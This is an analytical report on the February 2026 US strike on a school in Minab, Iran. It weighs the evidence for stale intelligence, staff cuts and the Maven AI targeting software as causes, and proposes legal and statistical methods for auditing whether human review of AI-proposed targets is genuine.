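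A family cannot learn about their own case from totals. Someone outside the chain of command has to read the folder, usually in a closed session of a legislative committee. Members with security clearance could examine a random sample of folders, along with those for every strike that led to a credible report of civilian harm, and publish only their conclusions. The public would then depend on the members' diligence and independence, and a member who heard an official mislead the public might be unable to correct the official. The committee could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand to always release a few answers, such as whether a model's output was in the folder before the approval.

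## The Minab school strike as a worked case

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Within days, critics suspected that AI had picked the school. Public accounts then shifted to blaming human analysts, and later shifted partly back toward AI. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry, so outsiders have to piece the case together from leaks, satellite images and what the missiles left behind.

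### What hit the school

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate the country's crackdown on protests, examined the strike. It used satellite images, videos, photographs, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements, and interviewed 73 people for its report as a whole. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), published by the campaigning outlet YAC News, quotes the mission's finding that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile.

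Amnesty International (2026) found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Two direct hits on the school during an attack on a dozen separate buildings suggest that it was on a list of aim points, not hit by a stray missile. The question about AI is therefore how the school got onto that list and why nobody removed it.

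The building had once been part of the base. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, states that walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. US databases still listed the compound as a military site. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the IRGC Navy's buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so the factual dispute is about the school building.

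The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The finding covers Minab and a second strike the same day, on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The State Department objected, according to International Business Times' *A UN Report Said The US Likely Committed A War Crime* (2026). An attacker has the same duty to verify a target whether a model or an analyst proposed it, so the legal question can be answered without knowing whether AI was used.

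### Why the death tolls differ

Most published death tolls for the strike fall between 150 and 175. The early ones came from Iranian officials and state media, and AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026) said the agency could not reach the site to check them. Airwars (2026) traces how the toll rose from 40, reported within hours of the strike, to 168. Some announcements counted only students while others counted everyone, and the blasts left about 40 percent of the bodies unidentifiable at first.

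On 9 April the Minab prosecutor cut the official death toll from 168 to 156 after what he called detailed investigations. His count comprised 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars does not accept an official's list until it finds independent sources for the names, so for a time its minimum count was 152. By 8 October it had raised the minimum to 157, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

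Coverage of the UN mission's report, such as *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), gives the same figures of 157 dead, including 123 children. The UN's own news service reported more than 150 people killed, including about 120 children. Because the exact figures match those of Airwars, the two counts may share a source and should not be treated as independent.

Older figures continued to circulate after the correction. On 20 July several UN special rapporteurs wrote to the US government about "at least 168 persons, almost all of them women and girls", in a letter published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026). The prosecutor's breakdown contradicts both parts of that description. Boys and girls attended the school on separate floors, and 73 of the 120 dead students were boys. The Airwars count is the best available because anyone can check it name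 by name.

### March: suspicion of AI, then of analysts

President Trump first said, on 7 March, that the strike "was done by Iran" and that Iranian munitions were very inaccurate. An Iranian strike would have made the question about US software irrelevant. Gizmodo noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asked about the strike on Air Force One, said only that it was under investigation.

Two stories already in the news made AI the main suspect for critics, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor. One was the military's reported use of Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and the other was Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. These stories showed that the military used such systems, which is evidence of presence, but they contained nothing about the file on this building.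 More than 120 Democratic members of Congress were more careful and wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran.

On 11 March the New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States at fault. It said investigators had looked into whether AI models, "data crunching programs" or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame, and that officials considered an AI error unlikely. The newspaper added that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The officials gave an early estimate, 11 days after the strike, when the inquiry had barely begun.

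The Washington Post published an account the same day, based on more than a dozen anonymous sources in the United States and Israel, some of whom knew about AI's role in the campaign. The version in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. This supports the report that old data was involved. But such an error can come from an analyst, a database or a model, and this explanation doesn't show which.

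A week later, on 18 March, Albergotti explicitly blamed people for the strike. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound was probably a deliberate target from a list that CENTCOM had built over decades, and that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. Even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. The sources also said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a naval base is a fixed target.

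Much of this account describes normal procedure. Reviewers "would have" looked over the target in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and if they had noticed an anomaly, they would have sent it for a computer-vision check that compares images pixel by pixel. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested that check. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in more information than people can. That may be true of a well-used system, but it does not show what Maven did with the Minab record, and the same article says Maven can suggest targets and help rank them.

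### June and July: an unseen note and bypassed alerts

At the end of June, Bloomberg reported a specific failure, citing people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. According to the article, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The Los Angeles Times also carried the article.

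The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the report's description of the database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. A replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described long-standing defects in 2020. The problem also affected Syria, where some target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

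The New York Times reported that the outdated images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed a playground. If both reports are right, the label in the database was further out of date than the images. Newer images might have helped, but a careful look at the old ones could have been enough.

It is also unclear whether the intelligence agencies did the optional vetting, although one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a neglected career field that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism.

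On 8 July CNN added to the June report, citing three sources who said officials had repeatedly bypassed warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", even though the target-development platform contained alerts for this purpose. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the sources' view that this decision contributed directly to the strike. The June account was that commanders lacked a fact one analyst had known, while CNN's was that they went ahead despite a warning that their facts were old. The two accounts can both be true, because an alert about the age of a record does not show that the building has become a school.

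### September: Maven's recommendation

Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They described compounding failures: old intelligence, outdated satellite images, cuts to civilian-harm staff, and too much reliance on AI. An order for an extensive assault had come in the last days of February, leaving far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. Maven cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence of the kind on file for Minab, but it did not.

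Planners may have had years to prepare the underlying list, but by this account officers finalised it in a hurry.

The most important claim for this case is that Maven recommended the school site as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported this. Other summaries emphasize reliance on AI instead. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a short item in a Russian business newspaper, lists old intelligence, late updating of images and excessive trust in AI. Erfan describes Maven's part in assembling the target lists but does not say that it recommended Minab.

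Some headlines claimed more than the investigators did. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, and a French one, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI. The text of both articles says that reliance on AI contributed alongside other causes. A reader who saw only the headlines from March and September would think the answer had completely reversed.

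The sources were better by September, since people involved in the review should know more than former officials describing usual practice. But they remained anonymous, and Bloomberg published no folder or log. The sources may also have had reasons to stress some causes over others. For example, officers whose colleagues lost their jobs in the civilian-harm cuts would want the cuts reported, and a command may find it easier to admit trusting software too much than ignoring an alert.

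### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

On Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had dismantled most of the units whose job was to reduce harm to civilians. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that their staff was cut by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

With a list of 1,000 targets, each member of a team of ten would have had 100 to check, while the one person who remained had all 1,000. Working on nothing else for eight hours, that person would have had under 30 seconds per target. The larger team might also have missed the school, since it would have started with the same database. But its members would have been looking for schools, which was not the main task of the people building the list.

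The cuts are an explanation that doesn't involve machine learning. They also make the reports of over-reliance easier to believe, because people who know the usual reviewer is gone have more reason to hope the software will catch mistakes.

### Why stale data and AI are not rival explanations

Old data and AI could both have contributed to the strike, because they belong to different steps in targeting. The database entry was wrong years before the war. Software that read the entry could then pass it to an officer as a proposed target, with a map, a priority and a choice of weapons, without misreading any images. Much of the argument since March has instead treated old data and AI as alternatives, taking evidence for one as evidence against the other.

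Speed can leave more errors unexamined even when software adds none of its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of the entries in a target database are wrong and reviewers have time to examine 200 entries properly before an attack. If staff assemble a list of 200 targets by hand, it will contain about two wrong entries, and the reviewers will examine both. If software assembles 1,000 targets in the same time, about ten will be wrong, and about eight of those will go forward without proper review because the reviewers can still examine only 200.

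Both cases involve the same flawed database and equally capable reviewers. Someone investigating one of the eight bad strikes would find that it relied on an outdated record and could truthfully blame the data. But the strike would probably not have happened if the list had grown no faster than people could check it. An army could remove the danger by correcting the database, limiting the list to what its reviewers can check, or adding reviewers.

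Albergotti is right that software could also have reduced errors. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. In the example, a tool that caught eight of the ten wrong entries on the longer list would leave two, as many as on the list that staff assembled by hand. Whether AI made the Minab strike more or less likely depends on how the military used it, and the reports suggest that Maven sped up target proposals without checking the records behind them.

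The accounts from March and September also conflict less than they seem to, because "AI error" has several meanings. It can mean that a model mistook a school for a barracks, that software repeated a mistake already in the database, or that people skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. An official who had ruled out only the first of these could have told the New York Times in March that an AI error was unlikely, and could still agree with everything Bloomberg reported in September. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports a similar view from former officials nine months into the war, that the systems largely worked as programmed and the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

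### Palantir's reply and what changed afterwards

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is a reasonable description of the division of responsibility, since the Defense Intelligence Agency runs the database and the military decides which checks to make. It is also consistent with the reports that Maven passed along a bad record, because software can do exactly what its contract asks and still speed a mistake towards approval.

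After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that, in its words, "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inaccuracies that people had missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The change shows that Palantir could build such a check within months, and makes it more credible that Maven lacked one in February, as the disappointed CENTCOM staff implied. It does not prove that the earlier version broke any promise, because companies often improve a product after an accident that was not their fault.

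CENTCOM also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The new checks will help only if they cover information outside the main database. A tool that compared the Minab entry with the rest of MIDB might have found it consistent and missed the analyst's note, which was in another system. A tool that checked the entry against a recent photograph would have been much more likely to catch the error.

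### Grading the four claims

| Claim | Grade | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Established | CENTCOM's statements that it used AI tools in the campaign, and reports that Maven supported the first day's strikes | Nothing that would change the answer |
| Contribution | Probable for Maven, open for machine learning | Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site | A record of which part of Maven produced the recommendation |
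| Reliance | Plausible but unproven | Officials' account that staff relied too much on AI | What the approving officer saw and checked |
| Machine engagement | Very unlikely | Reports that officers created the coordinates, and the finding that the missile hit the intended building | The launch order |

Contribution needs two grades because Maven combines trained models with ordinary software. If "recommended" means that a vision model detected military activity at the compound, or that a trained model moved the site up the list, machine learning contributed. If Maven only searched the old database for IRGC Navy facilities and displayed the results, an ordinary query produced the recommendation. Albergotti's point that AI was mostly for unknown or moving targets makes an ordinary query more likely for a fixed base, but that point is an inference about usual practice and predates any report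 that Maven recommended the site.

In April, Klare called AI's role in the Minab strike unclear. The September reporting makes it much more likely that Maven was part of the process that led to the strike, but it does not show that the process used a machine learning model.

Reliance is also difficult to establish because it depends on what the officer would have done without Maven. She might have approved the compound from the database entry alone, because it had been on file as a military site for years. In that case she relied on the record, and Maven only displayed it. If she would normally have compared recent photographs but skipped that step because Maven had not flagged a problem, then the approval did depend on the software. The reports that some staff expected Maven to flag problems support the second possibility, but they do not show that the person who approved this target was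 among them.

CNN's account is evidence against that kind of reliance. If the platform displayed an alert and officers dismissed it, they were overriding the software, which is the opposite of automation bias. But the target-development platform in CNN's report may not have been Maven. Officers could have dismissed an alert in one program and then been reassured by the lack of one in another. The logs would show whether this happened, but the testimony published so far does not.

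There is good evidence against machine engagement, and no source has suggested that a missile selected the school as its target. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that CENTCOM officers created the target coordinates, and the UN mission found that the missiles hit their intended targets. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this adds little because he spoke as an outside commentator.

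### The unpublished inquiry

The US military opened a formal investigation within two weeks of the strike, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Pentagon leaders said they had assigned it to an unnamed general officer from outside CENTCOM. Members of Congress say the officer submitted a first version in April and CENTCOM has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. This defeats much of the purpose of appointing an outsider, because the command whose conduct is in question controls when the findings come out.

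Officials meanwhile came closer to an admission. On 19 May Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June Trump said that "mistakes are made" and "war is nasty" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). Neither remark explained how the school had become a target. By early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press had independently reconstructed it. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the version in The Philadelphia Inquirer, notes that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately.

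On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesperson said that the incident was still under investigation and declined to comment further. On 23 October EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished and AI's role as unresolved.

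Some delay is normal because lawyers have to review such a report, and parts of it will describe how US intelligence works. These reasons apply less to a one-page summary of whether Maven proposed the site, whether anyone dismissed an alert, and whether vetting took place. The military has already changed its procedures in response to the strike, so it presumably has a view on what went wrong.

### The records that would settle it

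Publishing the inquiry would help, but a summary that blamed "outdated intelligence" would leave the question about AI where it was in March. An investigator with access should ask for the following records:

- **The target folder, with its editing history.** It should show who first proposed the site, when its listing as a military facility was last checked, and whether any model's output was in the file before the approval.
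- **Maven's log for the site.** This needs to identify the component behind the recommendation, whether a trained model, a written rule or a database search, along with the software version and the information on the screen.
- **The alerts to re-verify old intelligence.** The time of each alert, the program that raised it, and the name and reason of whoever dismissed it would show how CNN's account fits with Bloomberg's.
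- **The 2019 note.** The tool's access records could show whether anyone opened it again before the strike.
- **Requests for vetting and image comparison.** If there were none, the inquiry should state that explicitly.
- **The approval record.** It should name the approving officer and list which files that officer opened and for how long.
- **The launch order and the missiles' mission data.** These would confirm who entered the coordinates and when.
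- **Both versions of the inquiry's report.** A comparison of the April text with the final one would show what changed while CENTCOM had it.

The folder and Maven's log would be enough to determine whether Maven contributed to the decision. Determining whether the officer relied on it would also require the approval record and probably an interview with the officer, because a file can be open on a screen without anyone reading it.

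Investigators could also give the February version of Maven the data it had at the time and see whether it recommends the school again, then repeat the test with Palantir's new re-review function switched on. If the new version flags the site from the same data, the military could have had a working check before the war. If it flags the site only after someone connects Maven to the tool that holds the analyst's note, the missing link between the databases was the more serious fault.

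## Testing whether human approval was a real decision

A record can show that a named officer approved a target at 9:14, but the entry would look the same whether she had judged the target for herself or accepted the software's proposal. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To find out whether this has happened in a particular headquarters, an auditor first needs to know what a proper review must establish.

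### What the law requires

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides the duty of target verification in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I into four elements:

- **Information gathering:** collecting evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Reliability assessment:** judging how far to trust that evidence, including whether it is out of date.
- **Legal characterisation:** deciding whether the law allows an attack on this person or object.
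- **Individuation:** confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one the evidence describes.

The reported failure at Minab was mainly one of reliability, because the database entry was years old. When a suspect in Gaza had given his phone to a relative, the failure was one of individuation, because the phone no longer identified the suspect.

Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but Article 57 covers every attack, including one that decision support software proposed. The duty applies to the particular person or object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the shape on the screen is a launcher and not a lorry. The duty also continues until the attack begins. Under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil it.

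The attacker has to do everything "feasible" to verify the target, which is a duty of effort rather than result. Commanders may take into account the danger of gathering more information and any shortage of reconnaissance aircraft. States also differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires a good-faith belief that the target is lawful. None of these standards sets a minimum review time, so the length of a review does not by itself show whether it met the standard.

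The US manual is still useful for judging a cursory review. The first feasible precaution it lists is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information. It also rules out attacking someone merely because he is a man of military age. One Israeli officer described a 20-second check that confirmed only that the suspect was male. That check therefore left almost all of the verification to Lavender or to other people.

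### Whether other checks can make up for a thin review

A quick check of the software's output might not matter if somebody else examines the target properly. Israel has argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, as Wolf (2025) notes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations in which, after a system locates a target, a team of experts weighs the value of the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality of an attack.

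Sari's analysis partly supports this argument, because he finds that no single stage of targeting fulfils the whole duty. Staff carry out the four elements across the process, and the last, individuation, comes just before the attack.

But a later check can also repeat an earlier mistake. Sari points out that validation tests the target as its folder describes it, sometimes weeks before the attack. If the folder wrongly says that a baker commands a rocket unit, a lawyer may correctly conclude from it that the law allows an attack on him. Wolf argues that attackers must take feasible precautions at every stage where a mistake could endanger a civilian. He gives the example of staff who study a factory carefully and then order pilots to attack from so high up that they hit a similar factory nearby.

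Suppose a model identifies 1,000 people as fighters, but 100 of them are civilians (these numbers are invented). The first reviewers catch 20 of the errors, leaving 80. If a second team gathers new evidence about who each person is and catches three-quarters of the remaining errors, 20 are left. If the second team considers only the likely damage to neighbouring houses, it may reject some strikes, but it has no particular reason to reject the ones aimed at civilians.

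A cursory review is therefore acceptable only if a later review checks the same fact, preferably with evidence the model did not use. Wolf considers it unrealistic for an officer to retrace how a complex model reached its answer in the time available. The officer can look over some of the model's data and judge whether the result seems right, or can check new information. The Danish manual goes further, calling for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. An army that relies on the wider process should be able to show which later step would have caught a wrong name.

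### Experiments on automation bias

Many legal scholars worry that reviewers will defer to the software. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, for example, lists cognitive bias among the things that can distort oversight. Shereshevsky (2026) objects in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that scholars have often assumed automation bias without evidence. People can also show *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good.

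Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes (*Black Box Warfare*, July 2026). Participants were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information removed the gap. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the effect.

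This experiment is the closest of these to real targeting, but reviewers who approve fewer of the software's proposals may not be catching more of its mistakes, since a reviewer who distrusts software may refuse good and bad proposals alike. If an explanation makes reviewers approve more often, they may have understood the evidence better or merely felt reassured. An auditor would want to know whether the explanation also made them refuse more of the bad proposals.

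*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured mistakes directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The study compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Each person had 10 or 7 seconds to look, gave an answer, and then usually received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the person could then change their answer.

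On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 cases (3.9 percent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent) for the public. About half of those trials had correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that on the trials with wrong advice, 8.3 percent of the cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18.2 percent of the public's, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The 95 percent confidence interval for the cadets is 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

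Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. They counted advice as followed only if the person changed an answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier trials, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, so about 524 easier trials should have included AI advice, close to the 516 they counted. The count therefore seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept her answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

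The cadets reacted more to claims about testing than to whether the adviser was human. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues consider this good calibration. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an army could presumably also raise the switching rate by overselling its software.

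Australian researchers found that on-screen labels had no clear effect in either direction on trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had the trainees play the gunner of a remote weapon. Each watched 12 video clips and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared with, for example, a rifle or a camera. The labels were correct, wrong or absent. The first round had 54 participants and clear video, and the second had 27 others and blurred video. In the clear clips showing a rifle or a camera, decisions were correct 78.6 percent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 percent with no labels and 75.9 percent with wrong labels.

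The study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing with a rifle in the blurred clips was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label, but even this 17-point gap was not statistically significant. Correct labels also did not help where participants most needed help. In the clear clips, their estimated chance of correctly holding fire on a person in military clothing with an oddly shaped camera was only 32 percent, whether the label was right or wrong.

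Older experiments found more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians. They reversed their own identifications when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. In a 2020 experiment, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, 35 percent of participants identified a particular person as a terrorist after learning that an AI had done so, compared with almost nobody in the group that wasn't given the AI's answer.

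### Why the findings differ and how far they apply

Part of the disagreement probably comes from who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers civilian research and counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to take care over tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. The West Point cadets' low error rate fits this pattern, but they had also done better in the practice rounds, so skill as well as caution may have protected them.

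The stakes participants saw may also explain why the Israeli participants were warier of the software, while the cadets treated human and AI advice about equally. The Israeli participants saw how many civilians a strike might kill. The cadets were identifying drawings of aircraft, so their mistakes had no visible victim.

None of these experiments reproduces wartime conditions. A cadet taking a 12-minute survey has no commander demanding more targets and has not worked nights for a month. The Israeli study used serving personnel and a realistic system, but it does not refute the officers who described rubber-stamping in Gaza, where they said the army itself had approved Lavender's lists. Kahn and colleagues add that procedures may instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. A laboratory test of individuals would miss that organisational fault. They also doubt the early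 reports that reviews lasted seconds, and suggest that commanders' rules about acceptable confidence explain how the army used Lavender.

The experiments show that automation bias is not inevitable, and that its size depends on the people, the task and what they have been told. An auditor therefore can't apply a rate measured at West Point to an operations room in Tel Aviv or Tampa, and the reviewers there need to be tested separately.

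### What an auditor can measure

If the software logs what users do, an auditor can start with the ordinary traces of a review.

| Measure | Possible sign of a thin review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Approval within seconds of opening the file | The officer may have studied the site earlier, and a long review may include a phone call about something else |
| Share of nominations refused | Almost no refusals | The nominations may be good, and refusals may come from blanket distrust |
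| Information opened | Approval without opening the images or source reports | A colleague may have briefed the officer aloud, and an open file may go unread |
| Changes made | No corrections to the location, description or choice of weapon | A sound nomination needs none, and staff can make trivial edits to look diligent |
| Workload | Hundreds of approvals in a shift | Others may have done most of the checking, and a light workload does not prove that anyone used the time |

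Workload puts an upper limit on the average time an officer could have spent reviewing each target. An officer who approves 240 targets in an eight-hour shift cannot have averaged more than two minutes on each. If the army replies that others did the checking, the auditor can ask for their names and files.

The refusal rate is the easiest figure to misread. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 nominations and refuse 20. In the first unit, 20 nominations are false, and the reviewers refuse 18 of them along with two sound ones. In the second, 200 are false, and the reviewers refuse 20 of them. Both units have a refusal rate of 2 percent, but the first approves two false nominations and the second approves 180.

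A higher rate isn't always better. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

To interpret refusals, an auditor needs to know how often the software is wrong, but armed forces seldom publish error rates. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. That software is now at least two years old, and newer public figures are hard to find. The figures also measure recognition of objects in images, so they do not show what share of nominations were false.

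*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a more informative measure, which an auditor could adapt. The reviewer records her own judgement from the evidence before seeing the software's answer. For the cases where they disagreed, the auditor calculates how often the reviewer switched to the software's answer, separately for cases where the software was right and where it was wrong. Suppose there were 20 cases of each kind. A reviewer who switched 16 times when the software was right and 4 times when it was wrong was weighing the advice. One who switched 16 times in both groups was deferring to it, and one who switched twice in both was mostly ignoring it.

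This measure works only if the auditor knows the right answers, which is rare in war. It also changes the usual procedure if officers normally see the software's proposal first. For such situations, the study describes the alternative of comparing people who receive the advice with a separate group who judge the same cases without it.

### Planting false nominations

Wolf defines the "detection rate" as the share of the software's false positives that a reviewer catches. Auditors want this figure most, but they can seldom get it from wartime records because nobody finds out about every error. In an exercise, auditors can create the errors themselves and count how many the reviewers catch.

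1. Prepare false nominations that a competent reviewer could detect with the information available, such as a "barracks" whose recent photographs show a playground. Have other analysts confirm this without a time limit. If nobody could have found the error, missing it reveals nothing about the review.
2. Fix the number of planted errors and the pass mark in advance, and give the answers to someone outside the unit. Otherwise the unit could keep adding cases until it passed.
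3. Mix the false nominations with sound ones, using the unit's normal screens, staffing and deadlines. The exercise system must have no connection to live target lists or weapons.
4. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer refuses it for a relevant reason. Count the sound nominations refused as well, because someone who refuses everything will catch every planted error.

The false nominations should also be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a quarter of the files in a test are wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious and perform better than usual. But rare errors make the test longer. If 1 percent of the files are false, a test with 29 planted errors requires 2,900 files, which would take ten reviewers about five days at 60 files each per day.

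The test uses 29 errors because reviewers who catch only 90 percent of such errors have about a 4.7 percent chance (0.9 to the power 29) of catching all 29. If their true rate is lower, the chance is smaller. So if they do catch all 29, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 90 percent of such errors. With 28 errors, the chance would be 5.2 percent, just over the 5 percent limit.

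| Detection rate to be shown, with 95 percent confidence | Planted errors needed if reviewers miss none |
|---|---|
| At least 80 percent | 14 |
| At least 90 percent | 29 |
| At least 95 percent | 59 |
| At least 99 percent | 299 |

Reviewers who catch 28 of 29 planted errors have shown only that they catch about 85 percent or more. To support the 90 percent claim with one miss allowed, the auditor has to decide before the test to plant 46 errors.

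Reviewers who pass the test may still approve some false targets. If a model makes 1,000 nominations and 50 are false, reviewers who catch 90 percent of false nominations will approve five. Whether that is acceptable depends on what later checks would catch and how feasible it would be to do better.

### What a pass does not cover

The calculation assumes the planted errors are a random sample of the errors reviewers will face. If all 29 are buildings with outdated labels, the result applies to outdated labels but provides little evidence about other errors, such as a phone that has changed hands or a new kind of mistake that appears after a software update. The auditor can plant several kinds of error, but needs 29 of each kind to support a separate claim about it, and cannot plant kinds that no one has anticipated.

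The result is also an average for the team. If ten reviewers share the work equally, and nine catch every error while one catches none, the team still catches 90 percent. Families whose cases went to the tenth reviewer would have no protection from that check. The auditor should look at each person's results, although testing everyone to the same standard would take ten times as many planted errors.

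Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably take more care. Spreading the planted errors over a long exercise and keeping their timing secret reduces this problem, but reviewers still know it is an exercise. They are not tired from weeks of war, and refusing a target will not let a real rocket crew escape. An auditor can add deadlines, night shifts and an impatient commander, but can't reproduce the fear or anger of people whose side is under attack.

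The test also covers only whether a target is lawful. Reviewers may judge that correctly without anyone asking whether to attack. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike every target. Software that supplies many more lawful targets weakens that restraint. An exercise could test for restraint by including lawful targets of little military value beside occupied homes and recording whether officers ever decline to attack them, and why.

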